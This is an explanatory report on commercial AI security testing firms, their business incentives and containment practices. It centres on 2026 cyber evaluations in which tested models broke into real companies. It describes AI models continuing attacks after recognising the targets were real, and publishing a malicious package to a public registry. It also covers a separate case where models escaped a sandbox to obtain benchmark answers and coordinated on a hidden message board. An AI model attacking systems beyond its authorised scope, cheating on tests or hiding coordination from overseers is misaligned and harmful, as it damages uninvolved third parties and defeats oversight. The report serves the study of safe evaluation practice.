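# Commercial AI security testing firms and the safe conduct of their own tests

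## What AI security testing firms sell, and how selling can conflict with testing safely

Developers of AI models pay security testing firms to find out what harm a model can do, either by itself or when someone misuses it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all use such firms before they release a new model. Some of the tests are themselves dangerous because the tester asks the model to break into computers. In 2026, models being tested at the Israeli firm Irregular broke into the systems of real companies that had no part in the exercise. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

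### What the firms do and who pays them

Most of the work is either red-teaming or cyber evaluation. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. With AI models, the usual target is the safeguards, meaning the filters and monitoring that block misuse of a released model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data and testing company Scale AI does this. In September 2026, its staff sent six models 1,849 written requests for help with computer attacks. The most compliant, a model whose weights anyone can download, gave usable attack help on 44% of them. Every closed model from a leading developer did so on fewer than 16%, and the best two on fewer than 1%. Graders score the request before they read the answer, then score how much closer the answer brought the user to doing harm. The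 two scores together determine how serious the finding is.

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can carry out computer attacks itself. The model runs commands on machines over a network, sometimes for hours. The tester needs an evaluation environment, which consists of the machines, network and fictional targets used in the test. The tester also needs containment, the measures that keep the model's actions inside that environment.

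Developers could do all of this in-house, and already do some of it. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it uses outside partners because they bring more varied scenarios than it could build alone and provide an independent assessment. According to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Irregular's automated environment also spares a developer from needing hundreds of security staff to test by hand.

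The developer whose model is being tested pays for the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms at one large customer. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in subsidised use of its models, and no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment.

In return, the customer gets a measurement that helps it decide which safeguards a model needs, and evidence to show others. This evidence usually appears in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Irregular's short note on its GPT-5 tests, for example, refers readers to pages 31 to 34 of OpenAI's system card for more detail.

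### One cyber evaluation, from the order to the report

The order for a test comes shortly before a model's release. Irregular's 2026 blog post *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the firm's typical turnaround as 48 to 72 hours. In that time, the firm runs at least thousands of simulations on the model awaiting release and a baseline model, and often on other models too.

The scenarios come from the firm's own library. In one, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. It has to survey the company's machines, find and use private keys, extract data from a production database (the live database a business runs on) and try to avoid detection. The company is fictional. Irregular's engineers make up a name and check that no real company or website already has it, but the check failed for this scenario.

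Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tasks in which the attacker must retrieve hidden text, called the flag, from a target machine. According to Irregular's description of its testing platform, the model receives a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools, such as one that runs commands. It then has a limited number of interactions to find the flag. The flag is a random string that nobody could guess. A run counts as solved if the string appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text, so scoring needs no human judgement.

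The customer and the testing firm can each supply part of a test's set-up, so each can be wrong about the other's part. In Anthropic's tests on Irregular's environments, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but whether it had access depended on Irregular's network.

Some test networks are closed, and others have controlled access to the internet. Irregular argues that access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is less realistic. A closed network can fail through a misconfiguration, such as a connection someone left open, which careful people can prevent with tools they already have. It can also fail through a sandbox escape, in which the model gets past the barriers of the closed environment, and this may depend on a flaw that nobody knew about.

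The safeguards are often off during these tests. Anthropic runs them without the misuse filters and monitoring of its released models, to learn what the underlying model can do. It sometimes uses a "helpful-only" version, which will answer any request, however harmful. Anthropic says that leaving the safeguards off is safe only if the containment is adequate. OpenAI (2026), in a statement on tests by outside partners, also described lowered safeguards as a deliberate choice in some cyber evaluations.

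Every run leaves a transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, commands and results, and a run can last hundreds of turns. If a job consisted of 2,000 runs of 200 turns each (invented figures), a reader who spent five seconds on each turn would need about 555 hours, and the deadline allows at most 72. Software therefore has to do much of the reading, but it does this poorly. Irregular explains that existing monitoring tools also flag most of the model's legitimate attacks. By Irregular's own count, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went astray, usually late in the run.

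Reviewers also read transcripts to check whether the score is valid. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people read the runs and threw out successes that came from exploiting shortcuts. OpenAI wants reports to state which claim a test supports, what tools and budget the model had, and how the testers looked for such cheating.

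Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is an example of the reports these firms produce. OpenAI's model solved 19 of 197 tasks against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, and each of 22 shorter tasks at least once. Irregular warns that the model was tested without its cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the publicly available version. The report omits technical details of newly found flaws because some may still be unfixed. Assessors need OpenAI's approval before publishing such a report, and OpenAI says it gives approval after checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

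### The firms and their few large customers

Irregular started in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Irregular (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million, in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that its annual revenue had reached "millions". The Israeli technology site CTech reported two rounds a few weeks apart, of about $30 million and about $50 million. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* gives a reported valuation of $450 million at that time. A year later the firm had 50 employees, and Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported a new round, not yet final, at more than three times the earlier valuation.

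Gray Swan, which came out of Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million in May 2026, according to Link's *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (2026). RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* counts 11 recent system cards that name the company as an evaluator, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier* reports that it has more than 20 customers, counting both AI developers and other large companies. Scale AI does red-teaming alongside its other business, and Frontier Security, an American firm, also sells model evaluations.

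Investors have put more money into related firms with a wider range of buyers. HiddenLayer, which protects companies' AI systems while they run, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Alice, an Israeli AI safety company, has raised $280 million in total, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*. Several companies in this field, including Gray Swan, sell both tests and protection.

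A firm that mainly tests the most advanced models has few possible buyers. Irregular's known large customers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as some governments. If those four companies bought equal amounts, losing one would cut Irregular's income from them by a quarter. Their orders can also arrive together. Irregular described two weeks in November 2025 when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model, and said it was a partner in the evaluations during that period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, still calls the system of outside assessment "relatively nascent".

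### Where the business pulls against containment

None of the following mechanisms needs anyone to act in bad faith.

A developer chooses and pays its tester, and can choose a different one next time. OpenAI's rule against payment by result covers the current job but doesn't affect who gets the next one. A tester with four big buyers therefore has reason to avoid becoming known for holding up a launch. The larger problem for safe testing may be that buyers can't see how thoroughly a firm checks its own containment. They can judge how fast the work was done, how hard the tasks were and how good the report is, but they can't tell whether an engineer really tried every route out of the network until one turns out to be open. A firm that pays for that work has higher costs than its rivals, while its product looks the same to buyers.

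Speed is one thing buyers can see. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* reports that customers praise the firm's "unmatched pace", and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* came out on the day of the model's release. When the launch date is fixed, containment checks and the test itself compete for the same hours. In reviewing its own incidents, Anthropic named two measures that would have revealed the problem sooner: validating all internet access paths before the start, and monitoring the logs in real time. Both require time or staff. At a conference in November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressures in explaining the firm's error, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. His remark is some evidence that deadlines can compromise containment,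 but it is also convenient for Irregular, because it puts part of the blame on the customers who set launch dates.

Realism is a harder case, because it serves safety as well as sales. Irregular points out in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that new models pass most existing tests, and it offers scenarios that "closely mirror real-world operations". Developers have good reason to want these, since an artificial test can make a dangerous model look harmless. But a working internet connection gives the model a way out of the test, and a convincing fake company makes a real one harder for the model to recognise. Anthropic notes that a realistic-looking target is not a clear sign to a model that it has left the simulation. As models improve, the testing firm has to keep adding realism to have anything to sell, and each addition requires more containment work, which no customer is asking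 for.

Confidentiality terms can limit what a testing firm discloses after a failure. One excerpt that OpenAI has published from its contracts with testers treats the contract's terms and the tester's own work product as confidential, and requires OpenAI's written approval for publication. This gives OpenAI more control than a redaction right, which lets a developer remove material from an outside evaluator's report. Such secrecy has legitimate uses, such as protecting information about unreleased models and unrepaired flaws, but a tester that discovers a leak in its environment may not be free to warn other testers. Irregular's contracts are not public, but its conduct is consistent with such terms. The firm timed its own account to follow its customers' statements. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that in August 2026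 the firm declined to say whether other clients were affected. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, found that Irregular had told four developers in late July and that each then disclosed separately. Under such arrangements, the public mostly gets self-reports, which are accounts of an incident by an organisation that helped to cause it.

Finally, affected third parties suffer some of the damage. These are people or organisations outside the test whose systems the model reached. They are not party to the deal, so they pay no fee and have no say over containment, and they may not even know about the intrusion. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed it. It is unclear who would have to compensate affected third parties, because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, that depends on undisclosed contracts, the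 facts of each incident and the applicable law. Martin asked Irregular and its customers whether any of the victims was considering legal action, but received no reply.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All figures in this example are invented. A testing firm is considering having an engineer try each route from the evaluation environment to the internet before every job, to confirm that none is open. This check costs $200,000 a year in wages and delayed orders. It lowers the chance that a test breaks into an outside company in a given year from 10% to 2%. One break-in does $5 million of damage, of which $1 million falls on the firm, $1 million on its customer and $3 million on the outside company.

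| Whose losses count | Loss from one break-in | Expected saving per year | Saving minus cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | $1 million | $80,000 | −$120,000 |
| The firm's and the customer's | $2 million | $160,000 | −$40,000 |
| Everyone's | $5 million | $400,000 | +$200,000 |

The check leaves society $200,000 a year better off but costs the firm $120,000 a year more than it saves the firm. A better contract between the firm and its customer would not solve this, because even their combined losses are too small to justify the expense. In general, a measure that costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly probability of an incident by *d* is worthwhile if *c* is less than *d* times the total loss, but the firm will skip it if *c* is more than *d* times the firm's own loss. With these numbers, the check would pay for itself only if the firm stood to lose at least $2.5 million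 per break-in, instead of $1 million.

Liability could make up the missing $1.5 million if victims could sue and win. So could lost future business, which the table leaves out.

### Whether reputation keeps testers careful

An AI security testing firm depends on trust, so it has more to lose from an unsafe test than almost any other kind of company. Its customers are few and expert, and losing one would hurt. They can also check their own records, as Anthropic did when it found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. A break-in embarrasses the developer as much as the tester, which gives the developer a reason to insist on containment. Poor containment can also invalidate the test results. When Frontier Security tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, a network rule meant for software updates left the code-hosting site GitHub accessible, and the model fetched the answers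 from there instead of solving the task. A tester that wants valid scores therefore has to monitor its network connections, even if it doesn't care about harm to outsiders.

In the worked example, the check pays for itself once *q* × *R* reaches $1.5 million, where *q* is the chance that customers learn of a break-in and *R* is the profit the firm then loses on future orders. The lost profit must reach $3 million if customers hear of half of all break-ins, and $15 million if they hear of one in ten. Reputation is therefore a strong discipline only where failures come to light, which makes confidentiality and poor log monitoring more damaging than they look on their own. Customers must also be able to switch to another firm, and must care enough about harm to strangers to do so.

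The visible penalties have been small so far. Omer Nevo, Irregular's other founder, told Globes in September 2026 that the firm had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relations with them had grown stronger. The firm's reported valuation of $1.5 billion also suggests little damage. This evidence against the reputation argument is weaker than it seems, because Nevo has every reason to say so and a valuation reflects what investors expect of a growing market as well as what they think of one firm's care. Customers can also penalize a supplier by staying and asking for more. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, and OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees isolation, monitoring and incident notice with outside testers. If the resulting demands are enforced, reputation is working even if no client cancels a contract.

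Data on orders and prices would help settle whether a firm sells less, or on stricter terms, after a public failure than similar firms without one. Spending on containment before a firm's first public incident would be stronger evidence, because a firm that fears for its reputation pays for checks even when nobody is watching. Regular reports by testers of leaks that their customers had missed would also support the reputation argument. Incident rates at testers that sell nothing, such as government institutes, would give a baseline, provided that they run comparable tests and look equally hard for failures. The most direct evidence would come from changing only who chooses and pays the tester. Researchers came close to this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but they also changed other parts of the job, for instance by adding random checks of the auditors' readings.

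## How tests run by Irregular reached real companies

Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each reported that their models had broken into the systems of real companies during tests in Irregular's evaluation environments. Anthropic published far more detail than the other three, first in its 30 July report and then in a longer analysis in September. All of these accounts are self-reports, and the developers did not name the affected companies.

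### How a model in a fictional company reached a real one

Each of Anthropic's tests was a capture-the-flag exercise against a made-up company, and the model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access when it did. OpenAI reported that models in its own tests with Irregular were also wrongly told they had no internet access.

Falsely telling the model that it had no internet access may have done more harm than saying nothing about access. On a network without internet access, everything a model can reach must be part of the exercise, even a website that looks like a working business. A model that believed the statement therefore had reason to treat every real system it came across as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude, its model, might have behaved differently towards real systems if the prompt had said it had internet access.

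The invented company shared its name with a real website, so a model that looked outside the simulated machines for anything connected with the company could find that site. According to Irregular, the site lacked several common security measures and was easy for most of the leading models to exploit.

Anthropic's prompt put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, so it did not rule out the real site. Irregular says the attacking model received the simulated target's internal addresses. Both statements can be true, because giving a model an address does not forbid it from looking elsewhere.

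Anthropic's later experiments suggest it was somewhat optimistic in July, when it wrote that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In September, Anthropic replayed one of the incidents from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence in the opening prompt would have been far back in the model's context by the time of the harmful actions. A limit stated at the outset might still have kept the model from starting on that course, but the replays began too late to test this.

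Some exercises had also become impossible or reached a dead end, which gave the models a reason to look elsewhere. One model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its simulated target without finding the flag. Another lost its target because the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. Anthropic replayed the second run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that the target was gone. A working way to quit would probably have prevented that break-in, even with the internet connection open.

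### Anthropic's three incidents

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic did not say how many of the reviewed runs took place in Irregular's environments, so the rate there may have been much higher. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among runs that the review had missed.

Four of the six runs used the same scenario and affected the same real company. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. When it made no progress against the simulated target, it searched more widely, found a real company with a nearly identical name, and attacked it. Across the four runs, the model extracted passwords and keys for the real company's application and infrastructure, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the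 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but recognising this never led it to stop. In two runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. It also found user accounts whose names referred to capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI models had left them, which would mean that several had already broken into the company's system.

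Claude Mythos 5 reached real systems without looking for a real company. In its fictional company's files, it found instructions telling new developers to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software. The model published a harmful package under that name so that the fictional company would install it. But PyPI is a real service, so anyone could download the package. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and then PyPI's security system removed it.

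Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which deliberately install new packages to check them for harmful code. This probably limited the damage, but one company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to access the company's live database. The model had spent most of the session trying to register an account to publish the package. Early on, it wrote that publishing to the real registry would be an actual attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment.

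The remaining run involved an internal research model, the one whose target had shut down. It looked for the target on the internet, scanned about 9,000 others, and assumed the machines near its own were other contestants' targets. Using well-known techniques, it broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a means of remote control. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wants to see, though the model should have stopped sooner. Replays in September suggested that the decision to stop may have been luck.

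### What OpenAI, Meta and Google reported

OpenAI's case closely resembles the one with Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model mistook the real website for part of the exercise. It appears to have exploited a basic weakness. It then found and used credentials for operating the site. As of 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data, but its audit was still going on. OpenAI did not name the model or give the number of runs.

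Meta said even less. Its statement of 5 August, quoted by The News, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a model internet access, and described the attack on "a third-party service" as similar to cases other companies had already reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) adds that Meta had told the model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing Meta's disclosure. However, the *Irregular* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says Meta had not publicly confirmed which model it was. According to Frenkel's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Meta promised a full retrospective.

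Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. Sabin (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that in one case the model guessed passwords until it gained access. In the other two, it found credentials in a public code repository and used them to enter protected systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had mistaken the three websites for part of the authorised test, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google also said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did no damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model retrieved no information from the companies' systems.

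The fictional company in Google's test shared its name with a real one, but that alone doesn't explain how the model reached three companies. Irregular mentions one model that strayed to a site with a somewhat similar name and obtained credentials that someone had posted publicly. This may be one of Google's cases. Google's assurances about damage are hard to assess without transcripts or statements from the three companies.

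| Model | What led it to a real target | What it reached | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data | No, even after recognising that the system was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A package name in the fictional company's instructions | 15 systems that ran its package, and one security company's database | No, the session timed out |
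| Anthropic's research model (one run) | The loss of its simulated target | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Yes, after breaking in |
| OpenAI, model not named | A real domain with the fictional target's name | One website and credentials for operating it | Not stated |
| Meta, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | A real website with the fictional company's name | One third-party service | Not stated |
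| Google's Gemini | A matching company name, at least in part | Protected systems of three companies | Yes, after breaking in, according to Google |

### When the break-ins happened

The sources disagree about which months the incidents happened in. Google dates its three incidents to May. Constantin places the incidents at all four developers in May, as parts of the same tests. But Anthropic's report of 30 July dates the earliest incidents to April, and Anthropic has since dated its fourth incident to January. OpenAI's statement gives no month. In the research model's transcript, the model gives the current date as June 2026. A model's remark about the date is weak evidence, but it suggests that at least one run took place after May.

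The failure looks more serious if nobody closed the connection for months than if a setting was wrong during one week of tests. Anthropic says that the model in the January incident found the same way out as the research model. So this route was open both in January and when the research model ran, possibly five months later.

Accounts also differ on how much of Irregular's test library had the problem. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name may well have been confined to one scenario, but more than one had internet access.

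### What the tester, the customer and the model each did wrong

Irregular built the environments, and its most important mistake was leaving them with routes to the internet. It also missed that the fictional name conflicted with a real domain. Engineers would have had to repeat even a thorough check of the name, because someone could register a conflicting domain later. The target machine's 24-hour limit was another weakness, since a run could outlast it and leave the model with nothing to attack.

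It is unclear whether the open connection was Irregular's fault alone. Anthropic calls it a misconfiguration and says that neither company knew about it until the July review, but in the same report it also blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". If Irregular meant the network to be closed and made a technical error, the fault is mostly Irregular's. If the two companies had different ideas about whether the test included internet access, both failed to settle a basic question before starting.

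There is some support for each reading. OpenAI says that its tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that Google's model was not supposed to be able to get online. But Sabin quotes an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and who described the evaluations as typically having internet access. Irregular's list of remedies also includes a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with customers, which suggests that a technical slip was not the whole problem. The most likely explanation is a technical error that went unnoticed because nobody had written down and then checked what the network was supposed to allow.

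Anthropic, as the customer, told its model that it had no internet access without verifying this. It did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack. With the misuse safeguards off, it relied entirely on containment that another company had built. It also had transcripts showing the break-ins for weeks or months before reading them closely enough to notice. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI made at least one of the same mistakes, since its models were also wrongly told that they had no internet access. Too little is public about Google's and Meta's instructions to say whether they did the same.

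There is more disagreement about how much to blame the models. Models in a capture-the-flag exercise are told to attack, and Constantin argues that a model behaving aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is following its instructions. Google similarly said that it did not consider Gemini's behaviour to be misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In July, Anthropic likewise judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

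This defence works best for a model that makes one wrong assumption about a website and stops when it learns the truth. It does not work for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was dealing with a real company and continued. It is also weak for Claude Mythos 5, which made a long effort to register an account. In Anthropic's view, that effort would probably have shown a human contestant that this was no longer just a test. Anthropic conceded in July that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal, and by September it judged all three models more harshly.

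Anthropic noted in July that its most recent model was the one that stopped, which it said was consistent with more advanced models responding better. It cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and met different evidence that their targets were real, so their order of release alone explains little about why they behaved differently. The research model and Gemini stopped only after they had broken in. Better judgement can shorten a break-in, but only containment would have reliably prevented these intrusions.

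### The checks that could have prevented the incidents

Anthropic's July report names several measures that it or Irregular could have taken:

- testing all routes to the internet before the evaluation began;
- monitoring the evaluation logs in real time;
- reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly;
- telling the model that it did have internet access;
- stating clearly which systems were in and out of scope.

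The first would have prevented every incident, but it is more work than it sounds because the models reached the internet in different ways. In the scenario with the matching name, the model's environment had a direct connection. Claude Mythos 5 found credentials during its task that gave it internet access. The research model could reach the internet only through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own connections. Trying to open a web page from the model's starting point would have revealed only the direct connection. The test has to cover every machine the model might take over and every credential it might find.

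Real-time monitoring would have limited the damage. Software struggles to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones, but on a network that is supposed to be closed, it only needs to detect connections to public internet addresses, because any such connection is a fault. Claude Mythos 5 first reached the internet at about its 30th action and published its package at about its 1,400th, so an alarm on outgoing connections would have left plenty of time to stop the run. Such an alarm doesn't help in tests that deliberately include internet access, where someone has to judge which connections are legitimate.

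Reading transcripts after an attack can't protect the company already attacked, but it could have protected the next one. Anthropic had transcripts of break-ins from January and April. If it had read them at the time and warned Irregular, the firm might have closed the connection before Google's tests in May. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the incidents, says stored logs are a safeguard only if someone reviews them or has set up alerts, and may otherwise serve only as evidence after the damage is done.

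The two changes to the prompt would have taken almost no effort, but they are the least dependable. The replays with Claude Mythos 5 show that a model may disregard a limit after a few more turns of its own work. A truthful statement about internet access would at least have removed the models' main reason for treating real websites as part of a simulation.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models off the internet during testing is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, was more lenient, suggesting that the field probably needs new best practices even where testers follow all the existing ones. His firm does similar work for the same developers, so he has some interest in presenting the problem as hard. Mittelsteadt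 has the better case for these incidents, because finding the hidden routes required careful checking but no new technique.

### Why this was not a sandbox escape

Irregular and OpenAI both say that these incidents were not sandbox escapes, and Anthropic says that its models reached the internet by an open path. The details mostly support these accounts. Claude Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection. Two of Anthropic's models had to find credentials and move from one machine to another to get out, but those steps are expected in a hacking exercise, and nothing blocked those machines from reaching the internet. Anthropic also found no sign that any of the models was deliberately trying to leave its test environment.

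OpenAI had a real sandbox escape the same year, in its own testing, which did not involve Irregular. Its models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). According to Willison (2026), the model was trying to get the solutions to the benchmark it was working on. It was therefore trying to cheat on its test, whereas the models in Irregular's environments were still trying to retrieve the flag.

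The models in OpenAI's case also worked together. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the models had set up a hidden message board in May and June to exchange notes on cheating. The models eventually used it to work out how to reach the internet. Staff noticed the first breakout and cleaned up the affected system, but the models broke out again two days later. OpenAI learned of the second breakout only when Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked by unknown AI models. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, each model worked alone and did not try to hide what it was doing.

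Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, drew much of this contrast in the report on its own failures. It stressed that it had found its incidents by reviewing its own records, though it began that review only because of OpenAI's disclosure. The technical distinction is still valid, and it matters for prevention. Checking every route to the internet would have stopped the break-ins from Irregular's environments, but not models that could open a new route through an unknown flaw. Guarding against such models requires further barriers, and monitoring in case the first barrier fails. The distinction makes little difference to an affected company, since in both cases an AI model got into its systems without permission.

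Frenkel's article in The New York Times merges the two cases by describing the attack on Hugging Face as part of a test that Irregular ran. OpenAI had already stated on 4 August that the incident with Irregular was separate. The article also says that one of Anthropic's models chose not to pursue an attack, but all three incidents Anthropic reported in July ended in unauthorised access.

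## Who learned of the Irregular incidents, in what order, and what followed for the firm

Irregular learned of the break-ins from a customer. The four developers then spoke publicly about them one at a time, between 30 July and 18 September 2026. Irregular published its own account after three of them had spoken but before Google had.

### From Anthropic's search to the other developers

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations, starting on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic stopped all the evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified the three incidents it later published. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July.

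Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI's earlier disclosure of a different failure had led, through two other companies, to the discovery of this one. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the firm notified all the relevant developers in late July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
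| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the separate Hugging Face case | Nobody yet |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its records | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sent out notices | Irregular and, by 30 July, two of the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notified OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notified the other developers, by its own account | Meta and Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its report | The public, about Anthropic's models |
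| 4 August | OpenAI published its statement | The public, about OpenAI's models |
| 5 August | Meta issued a statement | The public, about Meta's model |
| 14 August | Irregular published its own account | Nobody new |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its incidents | The public, about Google's model |

A customer found the failure before Irregular did, which reflects badly on a testing firm. Irregular ran the network and could read its logs. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July was public, so Irregular had the same reason as Anthropic to check its own tests. Irregular has not said that it started a search in the six days before Anthropic's notice.

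The speed of the discoveries also weakens Irregular's argument that such runs are very hard to spot. Anthropic found three incidents within two days of starting to look for internet access, though its search missed a fourth. Irregular reported OpenAI's case two days after Anthropic's notice.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. Google told Sabin it had contacted the companies its model broke into, and OpenAI said the affected third parties in its case had received notice. Neither said whether those organisations had already noticed anything. If most victims of such tests are equally unaware, only people at the companies that caused the break-ins can alert the public.

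### Who decided when the public heard

Anthropic published six days after it found the incidents, and OpenAI published six days after Irregular's notice. Meta took less than two weeks, if Irregular's account of its notices is right, and Google took about seven weeks. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of Google's incidents, and it is not publicly known whether Google would have announced them otherwise.

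The confirmation came four months after the break-ins in May, but there is no public evidence that Google knew of them before late July. The silence attributable to Google therefore lasted about seven weeks, although TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google kept the matter quiet "for months".

OpenAI's statement also covered an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute told OpenAI about it on 3 August and published its own report on 4 August, the same day as OpenAI's statement. OpenAI may have planned to disclose the Irregular incident that day anyway, but a developer has little room to delay when the tester publishes its own report. Irregular let each developer choose when to disclose.

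Irregular controlled one step, passing the warning from Anthropic to its other customers, and seems to have done so within days. The developers then decided when to tell the public and how much. *ה-Ai ברח מהמעבדה של חברה ישראלית. מי אשם?*, a Hebrew commentary on who was to blame by the Israeli journalist Assaf Gilead (2026), argues that without binding standards, large technology companies set their own timing and criteria for reporting dangerous failures. The dates support this, since four companies with news of the same fault waited between six days and seven weeks to report it.

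### The refusal to say whether other clients were affected

On 7 August, Martin reported asking Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant wrong settings or undisclosed break-ins. The firm did not answer when asked whether it was looking for more incidents.

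Irregular later said it had already told all the relevant developers, including Google. The firm therefore knew on 7 August that the three named companies were not the only ones. The investigation may well have been continuing, but Irregular did not need its results to answer the question.

OpenAI's statement of 4 August mentioned related incidents at "other labs", in the plural, when only Anthropic had come forward. On 11 August, Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) listed Google among the users of Irregular's tests. These were hints that Google might be involved, but neither established that a Google model had broken into anything.

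Irregular made matters worse with the account it published on 14 August, which opened by saying that the firm had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". A reader would reasonably have concluded that the list of affected developers was complete, but Google did not comment publicly on its incidents until five weeks later. Further down, the post accurately says that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, although this is easy to miss. Irregular may have meant only the customers that planned to comment, but the opening sentence was still misleading, and the firm had the information to correct it.

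### Whether Irregular was right to wait for its customers

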